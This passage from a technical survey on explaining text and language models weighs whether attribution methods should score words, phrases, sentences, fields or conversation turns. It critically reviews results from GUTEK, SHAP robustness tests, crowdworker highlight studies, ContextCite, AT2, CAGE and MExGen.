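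Repairing the grammar may also help. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) compared a model's scores with one annotator's ratings of which parts of a text mattered. Removing grammatical phrases instead of single words raised the rank correlation from 0.31 to 0.66. However, agreement with an annotator measures plausibility, and the paper does not develop the result further because the correct phrase scores are hard to determine.

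### Finding the sentence with the answer

Rychener and colleagues also argue for sentences because a passage has far fewer possible sentence deletions than word deletions. Their Wikipedia passages average 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences, so an average passage has about 2¹³⁸ subsets of words and about 2⁵ subsets of sentences. Twenty samples would cover more than half of the sentence subsets and practically none of the word subsets.

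This overstates the difference, because fitting an additive surrogate doesn't require testing every subset. It requires enough samples to estimate one score per unit, which means at least 138 for the words and about six for the sentences, unless the method makes extra assumptions. With some methods, the number of model runs can even be independent of the text's length. *Extend and Explain* (2022) describes a method for long clinical documents that masks each block of text with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, 1,000 runs mask each block about 100 times, however long the document is.

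To test sentences as units, Rychener and colleagues built a method called GUTEK. It deletes as few sentences at a time as possible and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs. For a five-sentence text, ten samples are enough to try every single-sentence deletion and some deletions of two sentences.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues tested GUTEK on *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark they had built themselves. *QUACKIE* turns datasets of questions and passages into a yes-or-no task of deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They assume that when a classifier correctly predicts yes, its most important evidence is the sentence with the answer. The score for each passage is the overlap between that sentence and the one a method ranks first. Since both are single sentences, the overlap is either 0 or 1, and the average is the percentage of passages in which the method found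 the right sentence.

| Method | RoBERTa classifier | ALBERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| LIME, summed word scores, 10 samples | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, summed word scores, 100 samples | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| GUTEK, 10 samples | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Gradients, summed token scores | 74.7 | 91.1 |

GUTEK's lead over LIME is very large, but neither 10 nor 100 samples is enough to estimate 138 word scores properly. LIME normally uses 5,000, which Rychener and colleagues ruled out because they expected it to take close to 200 days on a single GPU. They report that GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 samples on a random part of the data, so a shortage of samples probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The two methods also differ in which deletions they try and how they fit the formula, so running LIME itself on sentences would have isolated the effect of unit size.

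The gradient scores in the last row are token scores, and on the ALBERT classifier they did as well as GUTEK. On Reddit posts, which average almost nine sentences, they scored 85.3 on the same classifier, against 76.9 for GUTEK with ten samples. GUTEK needed 100 samples to score slightly higher, at 87.0. Token scores can evidently find the right sentence for some models. The token scores that did badly on this benchmark were estimated from a few random word deletions.

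The benchmark can't show whether sentences explain the model better than words, because its ground truth is a sentence and a method gets no credit for finding the right words within it. Rychener and colleagues have a good reason for using sentences, because a single word may not be enough to show that a passage contains the answer. If the question is what the capital of France is, the classifier needs something like "the capital of France is" as well as "Paris". But that reason supports using a phrase at least as well as a sentence.

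They also validated the ground truth by deleting sentences, which is very close to how GUTEK computes its scores. Deleting the answer sentence lowered the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.62 for the RoBERTa classifier and 0.70 for ALBERT. Deleting everything else lowered it by 0.03 and 0.04. The answer sentence was therefore nearly always sufficient for the prediction, but less often necessary. The RoBERTa classifier's probabilities were so extreme that they changed by either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.62 implies that it still predicted "yes" in about 38% of passages after the answer was deleted. In those passages, something else in the text could also produce the prediction, and the benchmark would count an explanation as wrong if it ranked that text first.

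### Retraining the model and rerunning the method

Zafar and colleagues checked whether explanations stay the same when they should and change when they should, without assuming they knew the right explanation. Their texts were film reviews (positive or negative), medical abstracts (five groups of conditions) and Wikipedia articles (promotional or neutral in tone). They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each on all three datasets, and explained up to 1,000 predictions per model with SHAP and integrated gradients.

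Unlike GUTEK, the study by Zafar and colleagues simulates missing text by replacing each missing token with the "unknown" token. A missing sentence therefore becomes a long row of placeholders, which looks nothing like normal text. If sentence-level attribution did better in this study, more natural input is unlikely to be the reason.

Two of the tests come from an earlier study of token scores by Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. In the first test, one trains the same classifier twice, with different random starting values in its final layers. The two BERT models for film reviews gave the same label 98% of the time, so their explanations should also agree. In the second test, one compares a trained classifier with a copy whose final layers are still random. Those explanations should differ. Agreement means the overlap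 between the top 25% of units in each explanation:

overlap = units in both top quarters / units in either top quarter

In the earlier study, plain gradient scores for tokens failed to distinguish trained models from untrained ones. The average overlap was 68% between two trained models and 69% between a trained and an untrained one. SHAP separated the two cases much better, with overlaps of 65% and 29%. Integrated gradients barely separated them, with 56% and 50%.

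Switching from tokens to sentences gave mixed results. On the first test, with direct SHAP scores, two trained models agreed more on sentences for all four film-review classifiers and all four medical-abstract classifiers, by 5 to 22 points. They agreed less for Wikipedia articles, by 4 to 25 points. On the second test, sentences did better in 10 of 12 cases. Summed SHAP scores came out ahead equally often on both tests. Integrated gradients did better with sentences in seven cases and tied in one on the first test, but did worse in 10 of 12 on the second.

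Having fewer units can produce some of these gains by itself. The average medical abstract in the dataset has eight sentences and 184 words. The top quarter is two sentences, so the overlap between two explanations can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. Two unrelated explanations share neither sentence 54% of the time and both sentences 4% of the time, so their median overlap is zero. For words, the top quarter is 46 words, and the overlap between two unrelated explanations is almost always about 14%.

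This makes sentences look better on the second test, which rewards low overlap, even if the scores are pure noise. The largest gain Zafar and colleagues found on that test for film reviews or medical abstracts was 17 points, so little may remain after allowing for chance. Tokens also had almost no room to improve, because in the earlier study SHAP's top tokens for the trained and untrained BERT models overlapped by 15% on film reviews, about the level expected by chance.

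Wikipedia articles have too many sentences (117 on average) for this to matter much. Explaining by sentence lowered the overlap with an untrained model by 6 to 44 points, which is a real difference, but it also lowered the overlap between two trained models. The sentence explanations were apparently more sensitive to every change in the model, including changes that hardly affected its predictions.

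On the first test, counting exact matches exaggerates the advantage of sentences. BERT's top quarter of sentences was identical in the two trained models for 53% of film reviews, while its top quarter of tokens never was. But the top quarter of an average review has about 58 words, and two explanations that agree on 55 of them overlap by 90% without matching exactly. Also, in an eight-sentence text, the median overlap jumps from 33% to 100% once more than half of the pairs of explanations match exactly, and 53% is only just over half.

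When Zafar and colleagues reran SHAP on the same texts, direct sentence scores were more stable than token scores in all 12 settings. Chance overlap can't be the main reason, because it is the same for direct and summed scores, which cover the same sentences. Yet for BERT on film reviews, direct scores were 62 points more stable than token scores, while summed scores were 5 points less stable. Direct scores were also more stable for the untrained classifiers, by 19 to 66 points, so repeatable explanations don't show that a model has learned anything.

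### Fifteen percent of a review, or sixty-one

The flip shares that Zafar and colleagues report in an appendix suggest the opposite. These are the averages for BERT with SHAP; lower is better.

| | Tokens | Sentences, scored directly | Sentences, summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 15% | 61% | 68% |
| Medical abstracts | 25% | 55% | 62% |
| Wikipedia articles | 38% | 57% | 69% |

They found this surprising, since sentence highlights had worked better than token highlights with human readers. They attribute the result to scattered and redundant evidence. In one hostile review of a television soap, the most important 10% of tokens are spread over the whole text. Almost every sentence contains some reason to call the review negative, so nearly all the sentences might have to be removed to change the classifier's prediction.

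A rough calculation supports this. Fifteen percent of an average film review is about 35 words, or three to four for each of its ten sentences. If those words are evenly spread, removing every sentence that contains one removes the entire review. The sentence ranking required removing only 61% of it, which is reasonable for units that size. As the invented 100-word review showed, this kind of test penalizes large units even when every score is correct.

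In the earlier study by Zafar and colleagues, replacing words in random order changed BERT's label for a film review after an average of 58% of the text had been replaced. Removing the best sentences first took about as much text, at 61%. The sentence scores may still be informative, because removing sentences in random order might have taken far more than 61%. Neither study includes that baseline, and without it the gap between 15% and 61% is weak evidence about the quality of the sentence scores.

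The classifier's default label, which it gives to a text made up entirely of placeholders, further complicates the averages. If that label is "negative", a negative review may never change its label as evidence is removed, unless the remaining text looks positive at some stage. Removing single words can delete the criticism and leave the praise, but removing whole sentences can do this only if the praise is in separate sentences.

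These problems don't affect the finding that scoring sentences directly did better than adding up token scores. That finding is better evidence than the stability test because it depends on how well the scores matched the model's behavior. It doesn't show whether explanations should use sentences at all.

More recently, Basu and Chakraborty repeated the token half of this comparison on the same film reviews, using attention scores in their deletion test. The top 20% of tokens beat random ones 95% of the time for a Qwen model and about 84% of the time for Mistral and DeepSeek models, but only 50% to 53% of the time for two other models. So a few tokens can carry a long review's label in some models besides BERT, but not in all.

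### What readers did with the highlights

Sentence-level explanations are appealing partly because they provide context. Rychener and colleagues give the example of a negative film review in which both LIME and GUTEK pick out "worst" as important. GUTEK highlights the whole sentence, so the reader learns that the reviewer was complaining about the worst villain. But the classifier works from word frequencies, and such models normally ignore word order, so it probably had no information about what "worst" referred to. The context helped the reader understand the review, but it may have given a false impression of how the classifier processed it.

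To test whether highlights help people do a task, Zafar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label film reviews and Wikipedia articles. One group saw plain text, another saw the most important words highlighted, and a third saw the most important sentences highlighted. Highlights covered 10% of the text in both cases, so a sentence longer than that was only partly highlighted. The study collected 2,150 labels for film reviews and 1,950 for Wikipedia articles. The reported times are for a set of 50 texts.

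| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Film reviews, time | 2,111 s | 2,084 s | 2,104 s |
| Wikipedia articles, accuracy | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia articles, time | 2,292 s | 3,134 s | 2,047 s |

People were more accurate with sentence highlights than with word highlights on both tasks, but neither difference met the paper's own threshold for significance. Zafar and colleagues lowered that threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.017 because they compared three groups, and the p-values were 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia articles. The paper still describes the improvement as significant. Accuracy did differ clearly across the three groups on film reviews (p = 0.001), but people with no highlights were the most accurate. On Wikipedia articles, the overall difference had a p-value of 0.19.

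Even these figures are probably too favorable, because the tests treat every label as independent although some workers are more careful than others. Each worker labeled 50 texts, so 2,150 labels amount to 43 completed sets and 1,950 to 39. The large time saving on Wikipedia articles is based on about 12 people who saw words and 15 who saw sentences. If the reported spread is the spread between workers, the difference is roughly twice its standard error. That is suggestive, but a larger study could easily confirm the difference or find none.

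Later studies have found stronger preferences. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, built a BERT-based system that estimates the risk of psychosis from interviews, and asked 28 clinical experts to rate how easy its explanations were to interpret. On a scale of one to five, bar charts of important words averaged 2.18, token heatmaps 2.50 and sentence summaries 4.25. But the comparison involved more than unit size. A language model had rewritten the interviews in clinical prose, and the sentence summary appeared under the name of a symptom. The system chose the sentence by averaging its token scores, and the ratings don't measure whether that sentence mattered most to the classifier. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, the vast majority of participants also judged word highlighting negatively, although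 a few thought it could save time. They mostly suggested adding written explanations, which larger highlights wouldn't provide.

These preferences cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the top tokens of three language models overlapped with the evidence human annotators had marked, using about 400 examples per model. They then compared this overlap with how often the same tokens beat random ones in a deletion test. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models, so attributions that looked right to people were no more likely to be faithful, although the sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship.

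## Words against sentences in generated text

A sentiment classifier assigns one label to a review, whereas a chatbot may process thousands of words and generate several paragraphs, partly based on its own earlier text. Model inputs average 7,082 tokens in TauBench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations that Tang and colleagues use to test their tracing method. Explaining a statement in such a conversation requires choosing a unit for the prompt, a unit for the output, and a way to handle the model's earlier text.

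### What changes when the output is text

Picking one token from a vocabulary is a classification, so any method that explains a label can also explain a single generated token. A 200-token answer is 200 of these classifications, each of which depends on the ones before it.

Most methods hold the answer fixed, remove part of the prompt, and measure the probability the model now assigns to each token of the original answer, given the original tokens before it. Every score then refers to the same text, but the scores can miss influence that passes through earlier output. Suppose a customer gives an order number and a chatbot replies, "Your order is number 4417. I have cancelled order 4417." If the customer's message is deleted to explain the last "4417", the number is still almost certain, because the model can copy it from the previous sentence. The customer's message therefore gets a score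 near zero, even though it was the only source of the number.

Rezaee and colleagues have the model write a new answer instead. Without the customer's message, neither sentence would include the number, so the message would get full credit. But a new answer can also differ from the old one in wording, order and length, so this approach needs a second model to judge whether the new answer still makes the original statement.

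### How sentences became the usual unit

ContextCite, the 2024 method whose approach later methods followed, fits a new surrogate for every answer, and each deletion requires another run of the model. *TokenShapley* gives this computation as the reason ContextCite is mainly a method for sentences. When Tang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 64 deletions on conversations with a median of 77 sentences, it had fewer measurements than scores to estimate, so it could estimate them only by assuming that most sentences had no influence. It took 9.5 seconds per statement, compared with about 0.2 seconds for attention. Those conversations average roughly 2,100 tokens, so scoring tokens would have required almost 30 times as many scores.

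AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2025 for weighting attention heads, removes most of this cost. It learns one weight per head from deletions on a set of training examples, and can then score any new answer without deleting anything. The score of a source S is

score(S) = Σₕ θₕ × (1/m) × Σₜ Σᵢ aₕ(i, t)

Here aₕ(i, t) is the attention that head h gives to source token i while the model produces target token t, m is the number of target tokens, and θₕ is the head's learned weight. The formula averages over target tokens and sums over source tokens. A sentence's AT2 score is therefore the sum of its tokens' scores, and reporting token scores would take no extra computation.

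Sentences were still the usual choice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use AT2 to find which thoughts influenced the answer in models that write out their thoughts first, and their example source is again a sentence. Walker and Ewetz choose sentences to save computation, following earlier work. Tang and colleagues choose them because attention on single tokens is noisy.

Rezaee and colleagues defend sentences as complete thoughts, citing the philosopher Gottlob Frege's context principle that a word has meaning only within a proposition. Their method turns each sentence into a single vector and trains one network to give a low score, or energy, to a prompt and response that belong together and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that keep the energy low for a chosen response sentence.

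Rezaee and colleagues need 20,000 queries to the model under study to train their network, but none for later explanations. Their sentence version of LIME needs 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of 15 sentences, so the trained network takes fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. However, it cannot score individual words. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, since the networks mostly learn which sentences tend to go together.

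### Words and sentences in the prompt

Tang and colleagues' comparison of words with sentences is unusually direct because the unit was the only part of the method they changed. They used Llama-3.1-8B on 62 statements from ten conversations in ConFETTI, another collection of conversations with tool-using assistants, and 60 statements from ten conversations in TauBench. Each method had to reconstruct which earlier turns a statement drew on. Edge F1 measures how well the reconstructed links match an annotated graph, and source recall is the share of original sources that the method reaches. Both run from 0 to 1.

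With plain attention, sentences beat words by 0.16 in edge F1 and 0.13 in source recall on ConFETTI, and by 0.13 in edge F1 on TauBench. With AT2, sentences beat words by 0.11 in edge F1 and 0.15 in source recall on ConFETTI, but results on TauBench were mixed. AttnTrace, which runs the model on random samples of the context and combines the attention weights, did better with words, which raised its edge F1 by 0.07 and its source recall by 0.28 on TauBench. Tang and colleagues still use sentences for AttnTrace because the number of model runs grows with the number of units, which makes words impractical in long conversations.

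Sentences may have helped plain attention by letting many small weights add up to more than a single spike, since each turn gets the score of its best unit. Suppose one turn has a spike of 0.05 on a comma, and another has a sentence of 20 relevant tokens with 0.01 each. The comma's turn wins by 0.05 to 0.01 when words are scored, but the other turn will usually win when sentences are scored, because its relevant tokens add up to 0.20. Averaging out spikes can't explain the improvement, because plain attention's formula adds up the weights on a sentence's tokens and averages only over the target, which leaves a spike at its full height.

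For plain attention and AT2, the trial therefore compares two ways of pooling the same token scores. With AttnTrace, the choice of unit also affects which samples of the context the model reads, which may be why its result was the opposite.

The trial is small, and statements from the same conversation are not independent. Language models produced the annotated graphs, and people checked them only in part. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that matching these graphs shows agreement with an annotation standard but not what caused the model's output.

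*TokenShapley* has the same limitation, since its accuracy on 197 examples measured agreement with annotated sources. Its scores don't measure influence directly either. The method stores an embedding of the text before each context token. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored embeddings closest to the text so far and checks whether the same token comes next. The Shapley values are exact for this lookup, but the method never removes anything from the language model's prompt.

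*TokenShapley* includes one test of influence, on summaries of 1,000 news articles. The test removes the highest-scored sentences from each article and measures how far the log-probability of the summary falls. For comparison, the first row of the table shows how well the five sentences selected by each method match the annotated sources for questions about Wikipedia pages.

| | ContextCite, direct sentence scores | TokenShapley, summed token scores |
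|---|---|---|
| Match with annotated sources (F1) | 0.405 | 0.417 |
| Drop in log-probability, Llama-3 | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| Drop in log-probability, Mistral | 1.48 | 1.33 |

The summed token scores did slightly better at finding the annotated sources, but the direct sentence scores did better at finding sentences that affected the output. ContextCite optimizes for the second test, as the paper notes, but predicting the effect of deletions is what an attribution of influence is supposed to do. ContextCite's advantage on that test depends on the number of deletions. These figures are for 64; with only eight, its drops were 0.88 and 0.91, below those of the summed token scores.

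Rezaee and colleagues also compared summed token scores with direct sentence scores, using short biographies that a model wrote from lists of facts. They removed the facts each method selected, had the model write a new biography, and scored how well it preserved the original statement. Lower scores are better because they mean the method selected facts the model needed. For Gemma-2-9B, two gradient methods with summed token scores got 0.656 and 0.636. Leave-one-out on whole sentences got 0.588, and sentence-level LIME got 0.547.

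The results favor direct scores, but they are hard to compare because the methods removed different amounts of text. Each method removed every sentence with a positive score. Attention weights are never negative, so the two attention methods should have removed nearly the whole prompt, yet both got 0.859. A new biography apparently counted as preserving the original statement even when the model had almost no facts left. One likely reason is that the judging model could choose only between agreement and contradiction.

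### Fields and words in a decision about two records

A language model's output can also be as short as a classifier's label. In entity resolution, the model answers yes or no to whether two database records describe the same thing. The records are already divided into fields, which are larger units than words. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied explanations by field and by word for three language models on ten datasets.

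Records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, which the model judges to be different cameras, illustrate the two kinds of explanation. The word explanation gives "D850" a score of 0.8 and "D750" a score of 0.6. The field explanation gives 0.6 to the field with "Nikon D850" and 0.7 to the field with "Nikon D750", which reverses their order. These numbers are only an illustration, but the procedure allows such a conflict because the field scores are not pooled from the word scores. In a self-explanation, the language model writes the scores itself, and the prompt doesn't specify how to calculate them.

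Teofili and colleagues assessed how consistent the two levels were and tested faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring features. They found that self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. The study covered both levels, so using larger units evidently wasn't enough to make the model's own scores reliable.

Methods that alter the records and query the model again were much more trustworthy, but needed far more computation. One such method, CERTA, copies values from another record for which the model gives the opposite answer, and scores each field by how often changing it was necessary to flip the decision. Copying whole fields works well because the copied values are real, whereas swapping single words between product names can create products that don't exist. Teofili and colleagues also propose a compromise that uses the self-explanation to decide which changes to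 try first. It matched the quality of the more demanding methods with up to ten times less computation.

### One fact among twenty tokens

Pooling also happens on the output side, whenever the target is longer than one token. Suppose a chatbot writes a 20-token sentence in which only one token, a date, matters to the reader. Deleting a certain prompt sentence cuts the probability of the date from 0.9 to 0.1. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, that is a drop of

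ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.2

In an invented example, a 20-token answer loses 3.15 nats in total. The date, a single token, accounts for 2.20 of that, or 70%, and the other 19 tokens are filler that lose 0.05 each. In a 100-token answer with the same kind of filler, the date would account for only 31% of the total.

Filler can also change which prompt sentence ranks first. Suppose the prompt also asks for a friendly tone, and deleting that request lowers the log-probability of each filler token by 0.2 nats but doesn't change that of the date.

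| Deleted prompt sentence | Drop for the date | Drop for 19 filler tokens | Drop for the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of the date | 2.20 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| The request for a friendly tone | 0 | 3.80 | 3.80 |

The request for a friendly tone ranks first for the whole sentence, though it had no effect on the date. Explaining the date alone helps, but averaging over the target doesn't, because it divides both totals by 20, which leaves their order unchanged.

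Adding up probabilities instead of log-probabilities makes dilution worse. The probability of a filler token that loses 0.05 nats might fall from 0.95 to 0.904. Nineteen such falls add up to 0.88, more than the date's fall of 0.80.

Rezaee and colleagues give an example where tone and content seem to compete. A user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", and added "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, their method gave the instruction a score of 0.82 and the question 0.18. A GPT-4o model, asked to score the same prompt, gave the question 0.70 and the instruction nothing. Both results are defensible, because the question set the topic and the instruction set the style. A single score per prompt sentence can't show which part of the answer sentence it refers to.

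Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, measured dilution in models that write about images. Their method, EAGLE, scores regions of an image by their influence on the generated text. They tested the same explanations on every token in the generated sentence, then on only the "sensitive" tokens, whose score changed by more than 0.2 when the whole image was masked. Their insertion test adds regions in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and averages the model's probability for the target over the steps. Their deletion test removes regions in the same order. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so the table shows the difference between the two.

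| Task and model | All tokens | Sensitive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.142 | 0.254 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.241 | 0.335 |
| Captions, InternVL3.5 4B | 0.302 | 0.400 |
| Questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.049 | 0.184 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.083 | 0.223 |
| Questions, InternVL3.5 4B | 0.123 | 0.235 |

The difference was larger for sensitive tokens in every case, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 for captions and 1.9 to 3.8 for answers to questions. Chen and colleagues explain that much of an answer depends on reasoning and on the model's general knowledge of language, so fewer of its tokens depend on the image.

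Some of the increase is automatic, because the sensitive tokens were chosen for responding strongly to the image and then tested on how strongly they respond to parts of it. The comparison still shows how much a whole-sentence target can hide. However, EAGLE and two gradient-based methods ranked in the same order for all tokens and for sensitive tokens, on both insertion and deletion, for all four models and both tasks. A whole sentence may therefore be an adequate target for ranking methods, but it often isn't for finding the source of a particular fact.

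Shorter targets also allow a separate explanation for each fact. For the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves", EAGLE can search separately for the image regions that influenced "cat" and those that influenced "bananas". On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the highest-scored point for an object word was inside that object's box 78% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested smaller input units, dividing each image into 36, 50 or 64 regions. Insertion improved slightly as the regions got smaller, from 0.687 to 0.701. Deletion hardly changed, at 0.459 with 36 regions and 0.460 with 64. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that finer divisions generally improve faithfulness, since only one of the two tests improved from the coarsest division to the finest.

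### Influence that passes through earlier sentences

Neither smaller units nor a shorter target would help with the order number that a chatbot copies from its own previous sentence. CAGE, the method of Walker and Ewetz, handles this case by tracing influence back through the earlier output, in four steps:

1. For every generated token, an ordinary attribution method scores all earlier tokens, including those the model wrote itself. The result is a table with a row for each generated token and a column for each token that could have influenced one.
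2. CAGE averages the token scores for each pair of sentences and clips negative averages to zero. (Perturbation methods skip the token table.)
3. It divides each row by its total, so the influences on each generated sentence add up to one. These numbers are the links of a graph that runs from earlier sentences to later ones.
4. Credit that goes to a generated sentence passes on to the sentences that influenced it, until all of it reaches the prompt.

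If A is the table of links, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A holds the direct influences, A² those that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

For example, in one prompt Ann has three apples and Ben has four, and the task is to find twice their total. The model writes "Together they have 7. Doubling gives 14." Suppose the links are as follows.

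| | Ann's apples | Ben's apples | The question | "Together they have 7." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Together they have 7." | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | – |
| "Doubling gives 14." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A method that ignores earlier output uses only the first three numbers in the last row to explain the answer, so it ranks the question first and gives the apples almost nothing. CAGE also distributes the 0.70 for earlier output back to the prompt. Ann's and Ben's apples then each get 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.365, and the question gets 0.27.

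Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama and Qwen models of three to eight billion parameters. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than the same attribution method without the graph in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was between 11% and 16%, depending on the group of models and datasets.

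Another test of CAGE inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of school mathematics problems, and checked whether each relevant sentence got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit among the relevant sentences. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but the measure is too lenient for this to be strong evidence. In a problem with three relevant sentences and two unrelated ones, an equal share is one third, so anything from 0.17 to 0.50 counts as a success. Giving all five sentences 0.20 would get a perfect score, even though 40% of the credit would go to unrelated text. Tracing credit through several sentences also tends to spread it more evenly, which could raise the score by itself.

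The rule that links must add up to one also means that a sentence the model wrote almost entirely from memory still passes on a full unit of credit. For example, if a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then uses that fact, CAGE will credit some part of the prompt for it, however weak the raw scores were.

None of these tests measures what pooling loses, because they remove only whole sentences and every version of CAGE in them works with sentences. Measuring the loss would require tracing influence from token to token, pooling the scores at the end, and comparing the result with CAGE.

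Tracing by token and tracing by sentence could give different results. Suppose the model writes "Ann has 3 and Ben has 4. Ann eats one, so she has 2." The "3" comes only from the prompt sentence about Ann, the "4" comes only from the one about Ben, and the final "2" depends only on the "3". Tracing tokens gives all the credit for the "2" to the prompt sentence about Ann. CAGE first averages the links of the "3" and the "4" because they are in the same generated sentence, so it gives half the credit to the prompt sentence about Ben, which had no influence on the "2". Pooling the scores by sentence after tracing would have avoided this error.

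The results allow an indirect comparison of pooled and direct sentence scores. On one of the two deletion measures, CAGE with direct sentence perturbation did better than CAGE with pooled integrated gradients in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tied in the other. But this measure closely matches the perturbation method, since both replace sentences with end-of-text tokens. On the measure for mathematics problems, which involves no deletion, each version did better on two of the four models.

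Tang and colleagues also trace influence backwards, but from turn to turn. At each step their method follows at most three earlier turns, and afterwards it keeps only links at least 85% as strong as the best one. Single-step attribution of the airline agent's promise that insurance would provide a full refund gives the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tracing leads back to the turn in which the customer gave a health reason for cancelling.

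On TauBench, tracing raised the share of original sources that attention and AT2 found from 18% to 87%, on average across four models. Distance alone doesn't explain why single-step attribution misses so many sources. On ConFETTI, among sources within four turns, single-step attention found 65% of those one link away but only 30% of those two or three links away. With tracing, attention found about 90% of both.

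Turns are larger than sentences, and every step after the first explains a whole turn, so this method can mix even more facts together. If the agent confirmed a name, an address and a refund in one message, the trace will follow the sources of all three, though the user asked only about the refund. Turns seem to locate evidence only roughly. With AT2 and a Qwen model on TauBench, tracing got an F1 of 72% for finding the right turns and 40% for finding the right words within them. Tang and colleagues leave smaller units for later work because the graph would have many more links and scores for fragments of different lengths would be hard to put on one scale.

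## Phrases, paragraphs and other units

An attribution can use units of different sizes within the same text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, which scores sentences first and then divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Other researchers let readers choose the units, or derive them from the model's interactions. For citations, which are meant to show support, the best unit may be larger or smaller than a sentence.

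### From sentences to phrases

MExGen works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It finds phrases from the grammar of each sentence and limits them to about ten words. Punctuation, system prompts and the user's question get no score.
2. MExGen scores the coarse units, usually sentences, by removing them and measuring the change in the output. If the model reveals probabilities, the measure is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. If it doesn't, MExGen has the model write a new answer and measures how similar it is to the original.
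3. It rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, and opens a sentence if its rescaled score passes a threshold and is among the k highest.
4. It replaces each opened sentence with its phrases or words, keeps the other sentences whole, and scores everything again.

The scores can come from leave-one-out, or from C-LIME or L-SHAP, which also remove several units at once. C-LIME fits an additive surrogate, like LIME, but removes at most two or three units at a time. L-SHAP estimates a unit's Shapley value using only its near neighbors. For a small summarizing model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences into smaller units, all from the top third of the range of scores. For larger models, they split the highest-scoring quarter of the sentences, with no minimum score.

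Suppose an article has 20 sentences with six phrases each. Leave-one-out on every phrase takes 120 model calls. If MExGen scores the 20 sentences first and then splits five of them into phrases, the second pass scores the remaining 15 sentences and 30 phrases, so the two passes take 20 + 45 = 65 calls. C-LIME uses about ten calls per unit, so it would take about 650 calls instead of 1,200.

The experiments on larger models used a different budget, with leave-one-out for the first pass and then as many C-LIME calls as the document had phrases. For this article, that makes 140 calls, slightly more than leave-one-out on every phrase would need. Skipping most phrases therefore allowed more measurements per unit but did not reduce the number of calls.

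The saving matters most for Shapley values, which need many calls per unit. With ten documents of 150 tokens each, adding the units in one random order would take ten calls for documents and 1,500 for tokens. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) had already used a search that goes from documents to sentences to words.

Enouen and colleagues took 12 to 20 hours per question on one GPU to compute ordinary token-level Shapley values with 100 random orders and ten documents. Splitting only the important documents into tokens and generating the answers faster cut this to about an hour or less. Document-level scores took several minutes at first and less than ten seconds after further changes. But the document-level times were for a different model, which can process each document once and reuse the result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size.

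### How well MExGen did

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their explanations by removing up to 20% of the tokens and computing the area under the curve of the resulting change. Because their units differ in length, they ranked the units by score per token, so a four-token phrase with a score of 0.2 ranks above a 25-token sentence with a score of 0.5. They allowed the baseline, PartitionSHAP, which gives one score to each span of neighboring tokens, at least as many model calls as their own method. Higher areas are better, but only areas in the same row are comparable.

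| Task and model | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Llama-3 8B | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
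| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama-3 8B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD questions, Llama-3 8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

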